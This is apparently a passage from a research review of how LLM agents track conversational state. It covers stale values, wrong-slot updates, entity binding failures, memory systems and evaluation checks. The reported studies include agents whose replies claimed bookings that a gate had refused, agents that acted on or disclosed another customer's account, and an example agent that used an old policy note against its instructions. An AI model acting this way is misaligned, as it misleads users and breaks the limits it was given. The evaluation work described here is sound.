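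In a second experiment, using AppWorld's simulated apps, Pakhomov and colleagues varied both what the receipt reported and whether the change was in the database. When the change was missing, the completion rate was 28% after a receipt reporting success and 45% after one reporting failure. When the change was present, the rates were 49% and 38%, respectively. In tasks where the step had added a database record, Claude Sonnet 5 added a duplicate in 51% of continuations after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. The false receipt explicitly stated that no data had changed, so trying again was reasonable.

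### Testing whether the agent uses the record

With an external record, an evaluator can compare the recorded state with the reference state after every turn and calculate joint goal accuracy without asking a language model to interpret the transcript. The evaluator can also see which kinds of update go wrong. In the purchasing project, the models recorded nearly all the original prerequisites and cancellations correctly, but when the user dropped a prerequisite, Qwen3.6-35B recorded the change correctly only 68% of the time.

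However, an accurate record doesn't mean that the agent has the state right. Qwen3.6-35B failed about two thirds of its runs with a checklist that was correct at every turn. A gate can hide such failures completely. The researchers tested a simple program that remembered nothing and tried to book every request, and it succeeded every time behind a gate with the correct record. A high success rate with a gate is therefore evidence that the record is right, but little evidence of what the agent would do without the gate.

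An evaluator can learn more from the actions the gate refuses. In one set of runs, the gate refused 86 of Qwen3.6-35B's bookings, and in 70 of them the agent's reply read as if it had made the booking. The gate protected the records, but the replies could have misled the user. When the software told the agent about the refusal in the same turn, none of its 89 refused bookings led to such a reply.

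A more direct test is to change the record and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. Mehrotra and colleagues did this by replacing a missing number with an unrelated one. In the furniture shop, an evaluator could save a run, change order A's address in the record from Elm Street to Oak Road, and ask the agent where the lamp is going. If the agent still says Elm Street, it is relying on the conversation. But Elm Street might be the right answer if the customer has just corrected the address and the software missed it, so the evaluator also needs cases in which the agent should notice that the record is wrong.

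## Updates that change the wrong value or fail to take effect

An overwrite error can leave the old value in use, change the wrong slot or erase a value that is still needed. An agent changes the wrong slot if, for example, a customer cancels the lamp in order A and the agent also treats the lamp in order B as cancelled. A lost value may not matter until later. An agent that replaces 12 Mill Lane with 40 Dock Street in its notes has the right address for now, but it won't know where to ship if the customer later writes "send it to the first address after all".

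These errors are a useful test of the rival views, because a check that catches one of them can miss another completely.

### Old values that stay in use

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a text in which one variable changes value several times, then asked for its current value. They padded the text with unrelated lines so they could vary the number of updates without changing the length. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, was almost always right when the variable never changed. In 20-line texts, its accuracy was 91% with two old values and 51% with eight. In 80-line texts, it was 70% and 38%.

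Of the model's 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. When there were eight old values, the most recent one made up 44% of the old-value answers, compared with the 12.5% expected from an even spread. Such errors are easy to overlook because the answer belongs to the right customer and was correct not long before.

Larger models can handle more updates. GPT-4o made seven errors in 50 texts with 64 old values. With 256 old values, it gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases, even when it reasoned briefly first. GPT-5 and a Gemini model got all 36 right.

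More recent models failed on a harder test, which used warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations that depended on one another. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered what a particular slot currently held in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although nine of Opus's failures were replies that reached the length limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly from a snapshot of the final state, so the hard part was working out the state from the log. A wrong answer here need not be a stale value, since one mistake anywhere in a long chain of moves can make the result wrong. Few customer conversations are nearly this long, and Guo and colleagues don't claim to estimate how often deployed agents fail.

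Mentioning an old value again can make a model more likely to use it, even if the user says that it no longer applies. In one dialogue, a user changes their preferred learning style from visual to reading, and later remarks that visual is no longer current. Asked for the latest style, Qwen2.5-7B answers "visual". Moving such a remark closer to the question, without rewording it, raised the share of Qwen's answers that gave the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values with the remark in either position. With a weak model, a customer who writes "not Dock Street any more" could make the agent more likely to use Dock Street.

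### Why the old value can win

Before a language model produces each word, it gives every earlier position in the text a weight, called attention, and draws more information from the positions with higher weights. Guo and colleagues use the term "attention drift" for attention that favours old values over the current one. They explain how this could happen with a simplified model that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. If the current value has the score *s*₀ and *k* old values have the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the odds of choosing the current value over any old one are

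P(current) / P(any old) = exp(*s*₀/*T*) / [exp(*s*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*s*ₖ/*T*)],

where *T* controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the weights. Each additional old value adds a term to the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. Suppose that *T* is 1 and the current value scores 2 points more than each old value. The model then chooses the current value 88% of the time against one old value, 48% against eight and 10% against 64, although the current value's own score has not changed.

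Measurements in real models partly support this account. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the current value from a model's internal activity just before it answered. When Qwen2.5-7B went on to give an old value, the classifier still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. The figure was 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and never above 6.4% with shuffled labels. The models' internal activity therefore still contained information about the current value when they gave the wrong answer.

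The evidence about attention is less consistent across models. In Qwen, the old values' share of attention was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered with an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points and could have been due to chance.

The researchers tested whether attention affects the answer by raising the attention scores at the current value's positions and lowering them at the old values' positions, adjusting the amount for each input. They compared this with adding a written reminder of the current value just before the question.

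| Model | Correct originally (%) | With attention redirected (%) | With a reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 93 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 81 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | 92 | 83 |

Redirecting attention corrected 2,558 of these models' 2,848 old-value errors (90%) and preserved at least 98% of each model's correct answers. A fixed adjustment was less dependable. It raised Qwen2.5-7B from 38% to 69% but corrected only 13 of Qwen2.5-14B's 491 old-value errors.

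This is strong evidence that attention influences which value a model gives. The method is not yet a practical remedy, because it relied on a program that had already worked out the current value from the dialogues' predictable wording. A designer with such a program could tell the model the answer directly, as the reminder does. The reminder's results support keeping state outside the model, but they show the same limitation as the checklist in the purchasing project, since Llama-3.1-8B still failed about a third of the time when it was given the right value.

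### Where the old and new values are

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) looked for current and superseded values inside eight models, using MultiWOZ and the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset. The models had to turn a conversation into a database query, which may involve several slots, so they were not asked directly for a particular value.

A classifier could identify a value from the model's internal activity 96% to 99% of the time at the place where the user had stated it, but only 18% to 31% of the time three turns later, just before the model wrote its query. At that later point, the classifiers were much better at identifying which slots the query should contain. When the researchers supplied a slot's name, its value became readable 62% to 94% of the time. Guo and colleagues could read the current value so easily at the end of the text probably because their question had already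 named the variable.

For 304 updates in Schema-Guided Dialogue, both values remained readable in the models' internal record of where the user had mentioned them, the old one 87% to 90% of the time and the new one 89% to 94%. This is partly expected, because later text can't alter that record. But just before the query, a classifier could tell which of the two values was current only 48% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a related test, the larger models often chose correctly where the classifier had failed, so the classifier's failure doesn't prove that the model will answer incorrectly.

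The old mention also continued to affect the models. Dokme and Heck blocked attention to a value's mention and measured how far the model's preference for that value fell. The average drop was 14.66 units of log-probability while the value was current and 6.31 after the user had replaced it. Straight after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. An update can therefore take effect at first and then weaken, though by then a model may also be drawing on later repetitions of the new value, which the test didn't block.

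In ordinary runs, blocking the old mention corrected 17 of 28 stale queries (61%) by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39%) by an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Blocking unrelated text corrected 7% to 11%. The old mention therefore caused some of the stale queries, but many of the rest must have had other causes.

### Changing the wrong slot

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how models handle a series of changes to several things at once. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, then describes objects being added, removed or moved. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

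Tang and colleagues conclude that CodeLlama-13B gathers the relevant statements once the question shows which box matters. If it instead updated a running picture of the boxes, a classifier should be able to read the location of every object at the end of the text, but the classifier located fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects correctly (chance was about 12%). A classifier that only had to say whether an object was in the queried box was right nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%). There was also no sign that the model worked through the changes in order from layer to layer.

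This method needs a way to handle removals, because the earlier statement that the jar is in Box 2 remains in the text. The model attaches a kind of tag to the removed object's name, which makes the model less likely to produce that name later. When the researchers erased the tag, the model listed the object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number made no difference. In effect, the model uses the information that the jar was removed, but not the information about which box it came from.

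The original test could not expose this shortcut because no object appeared in more than one box, so removing the jar from every box gave the same answer as removing it from Box 2. The researchers therefore wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations in which the shortcut should fail. The table shows how often the answer wrongly omitted the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
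|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes "the hat" from Box 0 | 84 | 49 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56 | 27 |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62 | 1 |

The two-pill case is the clearest wrong-slot error, and resembles the customer with a lamp in each of two orders. The hat case is more debatable, because a person might reasonably assume the speaker meant Box 3. For CodeLlama, erasing the tag restored the missing object in 66% of the hat failures and 73% of the pill failures, but only 24% of the peach failures, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

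These were older models that completed the text without reasoning first. A model that writes out the contents of each box as it goes may avoid the problem, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current agents would cancel the wrong lamp.

### What "tracked state" can mean

The models in these experiments seem to work more by rereading the relevant parts of the context whenever a question comes up than by storing a value and updating it each time. For such a model, the tracked state at turn 2 is better understood as the answers it would give, or the actions it would take, if they were needed at that point. Saying that an agent "had the wrong address at turn 2" then means that it would have given or used the wrong address if it had needed one at that turn.

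These answers may conflict. A model may treat the lamp as cancelled when the customer asks about order B, yet include it when she asks for the total price. Its answers can also change without a new update. Guo and colleagues cut conversations short at several points and asked the same question each time. Pythia-160M, a very small model, failed 121 times. It already favoured the old value immediately after the update in 39 of these failures, and did so only after more text in the other 82. The larger models made too few errors in this test to show whether the same is true of them.

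The term is still useful because an agent that keeps notes has a running state even if the model itself doesn't. This is a good argument for keeping state outside the model, but each update to the notes still has to change the right value and take effect.

### Destroying a value that is still needed

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compared ways of updating an agent's long-term memory. They wrote 100 cases, each with six stored memories and a new fact that replaces one of them. Each case has three questions, which ask about the present, assume the old fact is still true, or ask about the past.

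In one case, the memory gives the user's home city as Berlin, and the new fact is that the user has moved to Singapore. One of the systems has a language model update the stored memories, and the model replaces Berlin with Singapore. A system like this correctly answers where the user lives now, but it can no longer recover where the user lived before.

PACMI, the researchers' own system, keeps the original text and labels each memory as active, in need of verification, historical or superseded. It also relabels memories that depended on the replaced one. When the agent searches its memory, PACMI uses the labels to rank superseded facts lower for questions about the present and higher for questions about the past. A separate step checks whether the question relies on a superseded fact and, if so, gives the answering model both the old fact and the current one.

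The table shows the number of wrong answers to each set of 100 questions. One of the two comparison systems searches by similarity of meaning, and the other, modelled on A-MEM, follows links between notes.

| System | Present | Outdated assumption | Past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM update | 0 | 53 | 58 |
| Similarity search | 5 | 72 | 0 |
| Linked notes | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| PACMI | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues highlight 58 errors by the plain update and three by PACMI, but the 58 include only errors on questions about the past, while the three are PACMI's errors on all 300 questions. On questions about the past, the plain update made 58 errors and PACMI made none. Across all 300 questions, the plain update made 111 errors and PACMI made three.

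Both comparison systems also answered every question about the past correctly because they kept the old text, so preventing this kind of loss doesn't require PACMI's labels. PACMI did better than the linked notes only on questions with an outdated assumption, and its errors on those questions rose from 3 to 50 without the step that checks for such assumptions. The test also made memory search fairly easy, since most systems could retrieve five entries from a store of only six memories and the new fact.

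### Keeping old values without using them

Keeping old values makes the first kind of error possible again, because any value in the store can be mistaken for the current one. A benchmark that marks answers only as right or wrong can't show how often this happens. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces StateMemBench, which is designed to recognise particular wrong answers. It has 322 questions about 234 long, simulated conversations on research, shopping and personal finance. A program replays all the updates to find the correct answer, and also works out the wrong answer that a specific bad habit would produce, such as repeating an old total without recalculating it.

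These are the results for four approaches using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. LightMem and Mem0 are existing memory systems. The researchers built StateMem, which marks replaced facts and withholds them from the model when it answers.

| Approach | Correct (%) | Predicted wrong answer (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 14.9 | 64.0 | 21.1 |
| Mem0 | 17.7 | 59.9 | 22.4 |
| LightMem | 1.2 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
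| StateMem | 36.3 | 49.1 | 14.6 |

LightMem gave the fewest predicted wrong answers, but only because it rarely gave any of the plausible answers. A low rate of stale answers is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of correct ones. The predicted wrong answers include both stale values and values that never applied but that the conversation mentions more often.

In other cases, an earlier decision still holds and the predicted mistake is to discard it. These cases matter because a system could avoid stale values by treating everything old as outdated. StateMem got about 87% of them right. It also flags facts that depend on a replaced one, but the flags lowered its score on such cases by 12.5 points in the longer conversations, and it did slightly better overall without them (37.3%). Fan and colleagues designed StateMem around the kinds of mistakes the benchmark tests, and they treat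 its lead there as an upper bound.

A simpler method worked better when the whole conversation fitted into the prompt. The model had to list each relevant slot's values in order, with turn numbers, and then apply rules such as "later supersedes earlier" before answering. On a sample of 60 scenarios, this raised DeepSeek's accuracy with the A-MEM memory system from 33% to 75%. A general summary of the same material, with the same length limit, raised it to 52%. If a model doesn't keep a running state, having it write one out when a question arrives seems to make up for much of that failure.

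### Which checks catch which errors

**An old value stays in use.** An end-state check catches this if the agent writes the old value into the database and nothing corrects it, or if the value appears in a required answer. Asking about the slot later is a more direct test, but asking immediately after the update would have missed 82 of Pythia's 121 failures. A multiple-choice question could also hide the problem. On a separate test of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 70% of the time whether it answered freely or chose from a list, but old preferences made up 82% of its wrong answers when it answered freely and 29% when it chose from a list. A turn-by-turn comparison catches the error whenever the agent's notes or actions reveal the slot's value.

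**The wrong slot changes.** A strict comparison of the whole database, like Agent-Diff's, catches this error if it is still there at the end. A later question reveals it only if the question is about the slot that should have stayed the same; asking about Box 0 won't reveal that the pill has vanished from Box 3. A turn-by-turn comparison also misses the error if it checks only the slot the user meant to change.

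Checking every query can also reveal that an update made a correct value wrong, which the final result hides. Dokme and Heck tested two ways of correcting the database queries of five models, each on 1,000 simulated goals. One edits selected slots and the other rebuilds the whole state with a separate tracker. Their success rates were 37.1% and 37.2%, but the selective method turned a correct query into a wrong one 0.07 times per goal, compared with 0.65 times for the tracker.

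**A needed value disappears.** An end-state check passes because Singapore is the right city. Joint goal accuracy, the usual process measure, misses the loss too, because the reference state after the move also contains Singapore and the agent can have every slot right at every turn. To catch the loss, an evaluator has to ask about the past or add the previous home city to the reference state as a separate slot.

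## Right actions on the wrong entity

An agent that cancels the lamp in order B instead of order A has usually called the right tool, but it had already misidentified which order the customer meant. This kind of binding error is hard to spot in a log because the call is valid and the order exists.

### Tool correctness and entity correctness

Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, grade the choice of tool separately from the choice of entity. Let *t*(*a*) be the tool used in action *a* and *ê*(*a*) the entity it acts on, and let *t*\* and *e*\* be the ones the user intended. The action is an entity binding failure if

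*t*(*a*) = *t*\* and *ê*(*a*) ≠ *e*\*.

If a customer asks the furniture shop to cancel order A, there are four possible outcomes:

| Tool | Entity | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct action | Cancels order A |
| Right | Wrong | Entity binding failure | Cancels order B |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong tool | Changes the address on order A |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong tool and wrong entity | Changes the address on order B |

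Many requests involve more than one entity. An agent asked to "Send Alex the latest launch document" fails if it picks the wrong person or the wrong document.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an agent that sends money when the user wanted to request $30 and one that correctly chooses the transfer tool but fills in the wrong details. Wrong details aren't always binding failures, though. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, describes agents that link an article successfully but give the link the wrong type.

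### Sixty tasks with confusable entities

Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 one-step tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. The agent receives a request and a list of candidate entities with details such as names, owners and dates. Some requests fit only one candidate. Others involve two people called Alex, several versions of a document, or a meeting that the agent can identify only by its time. A few are truly ambiguous, so the agent should ask which entity the user means.

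The researchers tested five models with six methods, for 1,800 runs in total, or 300 per method. Four methods required the agent to act. Two of these first narrowed the tools it could see, and another first retrieved likely entities. The other two of the six methods let the agent choose not to act.

| Method | Tasks completed (%) | Wrong entity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0 | 26.0 |
| Show only tools relevant to the request | 75.0 | 24.0 |
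| Show only tools needed for the next step | 74.3 | 25.7 |
| Retrieve likely entities first | 74.0 | 26.0 |
| Confidence gate | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Entity gate with recorded evidence | 26.0 | 0.0 |

No agent chose the wrong tool in any run, so a score based on tool choice would have been perfect for all six methods.

The errors came from only a few kinds of task. When acting directly, the agents chose the wrong entity in every run that depended on timing and every run that was truly ambiguous. They did so in 20% of runs where people shared a name or a name appeared in several systems. They made no errors with document versions, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records.

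The published percentages imply eight timing tasks and five truly ambiguous ones. When acting directly, agents made 78 errors, including 40 on the timing tasks and 25 on the ambiguous tasks, where they had to act and any action counted as an error. The error rate of about a quarter therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and we can't use it to estimate how often agents choose the wrong entity in ordinary work.

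### What the gate costs

The gate checks a tool call before it takes effect. Each tool has a list of entities it needs, such as a recipient for an email. For each of these, the gate collects plausible candidates and gives each a score *s* from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request. The call goes ahead only if the best candidate *ê* and the runner-up *e*₂ satisfy

*s*(*ê*) > *τ* and *s*(*ê*) − *s*(*e*₂) > *δ*.

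Suppose a customer has ordered two lamps and asks to cancel "the lamp". The lamps score 0.85 and 0.80, with *τ* set to 0.7 and *δ* to 0.2. The better match scores above *τ* but leads the other by only 0.05, which is less than *δ*, so the agent asks which lamp she means. In the experiment, Babu and Indukuri approximated this rule by prompting the model to compare the candidates. The stricter version of the gate also made the model record its evidence for each choice.

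An agent that never acts takes no wrong actions, so a rate of zero isn't impressive by itself. The confidence gate withheld action in 205 of its 300 runs, although only 25 were truly ambiguous. Compared with acting directly, it prevented 78 wrong actions but also 127 correct ones. At least 75 of those correct actions were on kinds of task where acting directly never caused an error.

Babu and Indukuri report that the gate asked no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the task was labelled unambiguous. If the agent could have used the dates to tell two document versions apart but asked anyway, the question didn't count.

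The 31.7% figure also probably understates what a gated agent would complete in a conversation. These runs ended when the agent asked a question such as "Which lamp?", but a customer would normally answer, and the agent could then finish the task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) offers a better test of a gate because it pairs tasks in which the agent should hold back with versions in which it should act. An agent that always asks would fail the second kind.

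### Keeping hold of an entity over several steps

In most multi-turn tasks, the user names an entity once and then refers to it as "it" or "that account". In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) study whether agents keep acting on the same entity. They wrote 200 workflows, each a short series of requests, and tested eight models on them.

Their reference state is a binding-state map, which gives the correct entity for each role at step *k*:

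*B*ₖ = {*σ*₁ ↦ *e*₁, …, *σ*ₘ ↦ *e*ₘ}.

Each *σ* is a slot such as "the account", and its value is an entity. A derived slot depends on another slot, as "the account's owner" depends on "the account".

One workflow involves two customer accounts with similar names. Dana owns Northwind Global and Sam owns Northwind Labs. The user means Northwind Global, so the correct map is {account ↦ Northwind Global, owner ↦ Dana}. The last column shows what happens if the agent opens the wrong account and keeps using it.

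| Step | Request | Correct entity | After a wrong start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pull up the Northwind Global account | Northwind Global | Opens Northwind Labs |
| 2 | Add a call note to it | Northwind Global | Adds the note to Northwind Labs |
| 3 | Update its renewal date | Northwind Global | Changes Northwind Labs |
| 4 | Email that account's owner a summary | Dana | Emails Sam |

At step 4, the agent has the wrong account open but correctly looks up that account's owner. Babu and Indukuri call this derived-binding corruption. One mistake leads to three wrong actions that don't conflict with each other.

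The researchers distinguish two ways for such a workflow to fail. In drift, the agent's first scored action is on the right entity but a later one is not. In propagation, the first scored action is on the wrong entity and at least one later action is also wrong. No run can count as both, which matters because a defence can reduce one while making the other worse. If the agent starts wrong but later acts correctly, the run also counts as a recovery.

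The workflows put pressure on the agent in five ways, with 40 workflows for each:

- Several recurring events have the same name, such as four meetings called "Weekly Sync".
- A second entity with the same name and more prominent details appears partway through.
- A later step depends on an entity from an earlier one, as in the Northwind example.
- The request is truly ambiguous, so the agent should ask.
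- Three entities share a name, and the user gives the detail that separates them only once.

Agents drifted in 18% of the runs they had started correctly. In the 128 runs with at least three scored actions, the error rate was 3% for the first two actions and 28% for the third. But if all eight models contributed equally, these runs came from only 16 different workflows. The rise could reflect what those workflows required at the third action rather than how long the agent had been working.

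### How models update a binding internally

Research on the models themselves suggests one reason a reference might not stay resolved. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave four small Gemma and Llama models short texts about boxes. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to say what is in R.

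A model could work out the new arrangement as soon as it reads about the swap. Alternatively, it could keep the original arrangement and apply the swap only when it needs an answer. Oh and Demberg describe the second possibility in terms of binding IDs, which are internal tags that a box shares with its contents. If the boxes R, S and T have the tags 0, 1 and 2, the swap is a rule *ρ* with

*ρ*(0) = 1, *ρ*(1) = 0 and *ρ*(2) = 2.

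When the question is about R, the model changes tag 0 to tag 1 and finds the object that carries tag 1, the sock.

To see which account was right, the researchers copied a model's internal activity from one text into another and checked whether the answer changed. Copying the activity at the end of the question strongly affected the answer, whichever box the question was about. Copying it right after the swap had a weaker effect, mostly on one box. This suggests that the models did most of the rebinding when they had to answer.

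In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, were enough for 89% accuracy, while random sets of 38 heads reached 34%. These results fit those of Tang and colleagues, who found that models also gathered the relevant facts only after receiving the question. They found that the models retrieved an object partly by its position in the text, even when a later statement had added it to a box.

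An agent that receives "email that account's owner" may therefore have to work out again which account the user means, and it could choose the wrong one each time. This link to drift is only a plausible guess, because Oh and Demberg mostly tested a single swap between boxes with different names, and Babu and Indukuri's agents could also read their earlier choices in the workflow history.

### Locking the choice or checking it again

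One way to prevent drift is an entity lock, which saves the agent's first choice and makes later steps reuse it. The lock eliminated drift in ordinary runs, but if the first choice is wrong, later steps reuse the wrong entity.

The agents seldom started with the wrong entity on their own, so Babu and Indukuri planted the mistake. They added a line to the workflow history naming the wrong entity, such as Northwind Labs, as the one the agent had already identified, and stored the same choice in the workflow state. If the agent had a lock, they set that to the wrong entity too. They had 1,280 runs for each defence, excluding the ambiguous workflows.

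Some defences checked the agent's choice before each action. A second model call received the user's original description and the list of candidates, and its answer replaced the agent's choice if the two differed. One version used the agent's own model for this check, and another used a small model, Nova Micro. For comparison, a program with access to the correct answers made the same check.

| Defence | Wrong actions | Unnecessary questions | Successful workflows (%) |
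|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2 |
| Entity lock | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0 |
| Check by the same model | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5 |
| Check by Nova Micro | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2 |
| Check against the correct answers | 180 | 2,400 | 18.8 |

As Babu and Indukuri acknowledge, a lock set to the wrong entity predictably causes wrong actions. The experiment measures how often agents would have corrected the mistake without the lock. In workflows like the Northwind one, agents made 61 wrong actions without the lock and 1,011 with it. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest relative increase, from 52 to 442, but mainly because it made so few errors without the lock. With the lock, three other models made more errors than Opus.

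A lock can still help if the first choice is usually right. After a planted mistake, the lock added about 1.4 wrong actions per run. In ordinary runs it prevented drift, which without the lock caused at least one wrong action in 18% of the runs that started correctly. A rough calculation combining the two experiments suggests that a lock reduces total wrong actions if fewer than about 11% of runs start with the wrong entity. With the lock, the error rate in ordinary runs stayed below 9% at every step.

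The check by Nova Micro cut wrong actions by 79%, but success fell from 29.2% to 25.2%. Questions rose by 1,313 while wrong actions fell by only 718, so many of the extra questions must have replaced steps that weren't wrong. Some of these questions may have been sensible, because the agents' instructions told them not to switch entities silently and the planted line contradicted the user's request.

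It is also unclear how the check handles a derived slot. Babu and Indukuri suggest that the checking model can work out the account's owner, but the prompt they publish gives it only the description from step 1. In the Northwind workflow, that description identifies the account but doesn't mention its owner.

In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) found that models often rely on state that belongs to a different event. Each model had to choose one of six actions, and the prompt included information that would decide the choice but came from another event. GPT-5.4-mini followed this information in 96% of cases and Qwen3-Max in 53%. A simple program that checked whether the information belonged to the current event reduced both figures to 3%. However, the information practically named the action to take, which made it unusually easy to follow.

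Babu and Indukuri's results need replication. They wrote the synthetic tasks and also designed the defences, and many of the workflows share a template. All eight models in the drift study date from 2025 or earlier.

### Newer models and a familiar benchmark

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. They noticed that a lookup tool in τ-bench's retail tasks returns the first customer whose name and zip code match. No two customers in the original tasks share both, so an agent that always trusts the lookup never picks the wrong person.

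Zhao and colleagues tested 13 agents on 87 tasks, adding to each task a second customer with the same name and zip code as the requester. When the added customer came first in the database, the agents changed that customer's records or used that customer's payment method in 23% of conversations. In about four fifths of these cases, the agent never questioned whether it had the right account. Two of the newest models made the mistake in about one conversation in five. No agent made it when the requester came first.

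The agents are only partly at fault, because the lookup did not show that a second customer existed. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent will act without asking equally often with one matching record or two if its tools return the same results in both cases. In a separate test with single requests, such as cancelling a flight for Sophia Silva, they varied what the search revealed. The table shows how often agents took an irreversible action when two records matched. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

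| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents (%) | Newest models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The first record only | 79 | 93–100 |
| One record and a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 |

The newest models therefore handled the ambiguity well whenever the search revealed it. Results from older models probably overstate how often a current agent would ignore a second Alex listed in the search results. But a more capable model doesn't help much if the software hides the second Alex.

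A better lookup, which required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched, prevented the errors with little effect on task completion. Agents completed 66.5% of the retail tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer, and never changed or disclosed the wrong account. The absence of errors follows from the design, since the simulated customers knew their street and gave it truthfully. Even so, the lookup compares well with the confidence gate because it got the missing detail from the user and let the agent continue.

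### Which errors escape an end-state check

The two studies by Babu and Indukuri count wrong actions without measuring how many a check of task success would miss. If the agent adds the call note to Northwind Labs, a comparison of the whole database fails the run, because the note is missing from the right account and present on the wrong one. Such a check would catch most of the wrong actions they report. Final task completion can hide binding failures, as Babu and Indukuri say, but only in particular circumstances.

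When the added customer came first in the database, the agents in Zhao and colleagues' test completed 10.2% of the tasks. In about two thirds of those completed conversations, the agent had changed the other customer's account or revealed that customer's data, such as an email address or an order number. If the agent only reads from the wrong record and tells one customer about another's order, a database comparison can't detect the error. The drift study's scoring wouldn't detect it either, because it covers only actions that change something.

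Two records may also hold the same value. If Dana owned both Northwind accounts, an agent that opened the wrong one and emailed its owner would still reach the right person. If the user had asked for nothing else, the final state would be correct too.

Sometimes the agent corrects the mistake before the end. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use simulated websites while watching video of what the user sees. In one task, the user is cooking with tortillas, and the agent has to add the same ones to a shopping cart. If it chooses the wrong brand and later replaces it with the right one, the run gets full marks, because only the final state of the website counts.

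In 28 of the tasks, the user's words fit more than one object. The agent can ask which one the user means, but a lucky guess also passes. GPT-6.1 Terra passed 23 of the 28, but the score doesn't show how many of those passes were lucky guesses. Babu and Indukuri would count every such guess as unsafe. Their rule makes sense for an agent that deletes documents, while Chen and colleagues' rule is reasonable for a shopping cart that the user can check before paying.

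Finally, the check may cover only the records that should have changed. If the agent adds the note to Northwind Labs, notices the mistake and adds it to Northwind Global without removing the first note, a check of Northwind Global alone passes. A comparison of the whole environment, like Agent-Diff's, would detect the stray note.

An evaluator can find many of these errors without a judge model, because tool calls usually contain the ID of the record they use. A program can compare each ID with the binding-state map, including those in read-only calls. But an unexpected read is not always an error, because a careful agent may open both customers' profiles to work out which one it is talking to.

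## Right values from the wrong source

A program that compares record IDs can confirm that an agent opened the right order, but not that it had good grounds for what it did next. Overwrite and binding errors usually produce a wrong value, if only for a turn or two. A provenance error may never produce one, so it is the hardest of the three to detect from the outcome of a run.

### Four kinds of bad grounds

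A source may be corrupted, as when a faulty tool returns Monday as the desk's delivery date instead of Friday. It may be outdated, as when the carrier changes the date after the agent looks it up. It may lack authority, meaning it can't settle the question even if it is current. A customer's guess about the delivery date lacks authority, and so does the agent's own note of her address once she has corrected it. Or there may be no source, and the model fills in a date that sounds likely.

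A corrupted source can mislead even a careful agent, whereas an agent can usually avoid the other three by checking the right source at the right time. Which source is authoritative also depends on the slot. The customer decides where the lamp should go, but not how large a refund the shop allows. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance which source is authoritative for each slot.

### A refund limit from an old note

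Suppose the shop lets its agent pay refunds up to a limit and pass larger requests to a manager. In March, the agent reads version 7 of the policy and writes "refund limit $200" in its notes. In June, a customer asks for a $150 refund because her desk arrived scratched. The agent's instructions tell it to check the current policy before any refund, but it relies on its March note instead. The limit is still $200, so the refund is correct and the run passes.

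The shop then issues version 8 with a different limit. The agent goes on using its note:

| Limit in the current policy | Refund requested | What the agent does | What it should do | End-state check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $150 | Pays | Pay | Pass |
| $100 | $80 | Pays | Pay | Pass |
| $100 | $150 | Pays | Ask a manager | Fail |
| $300 | $250 | Asks a manager | Pay | Fail |

The agent makes the same mistake in every row, but the final result is wrong only when the amount lies between the old limit and the new one. If requests were spread evenly from $0 to $400 and the limit dropped from $200 to $100, only a quarter of the runs would fail. A benchmark with one fixed policy document would never show the mistake.

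### When a tool returns something false

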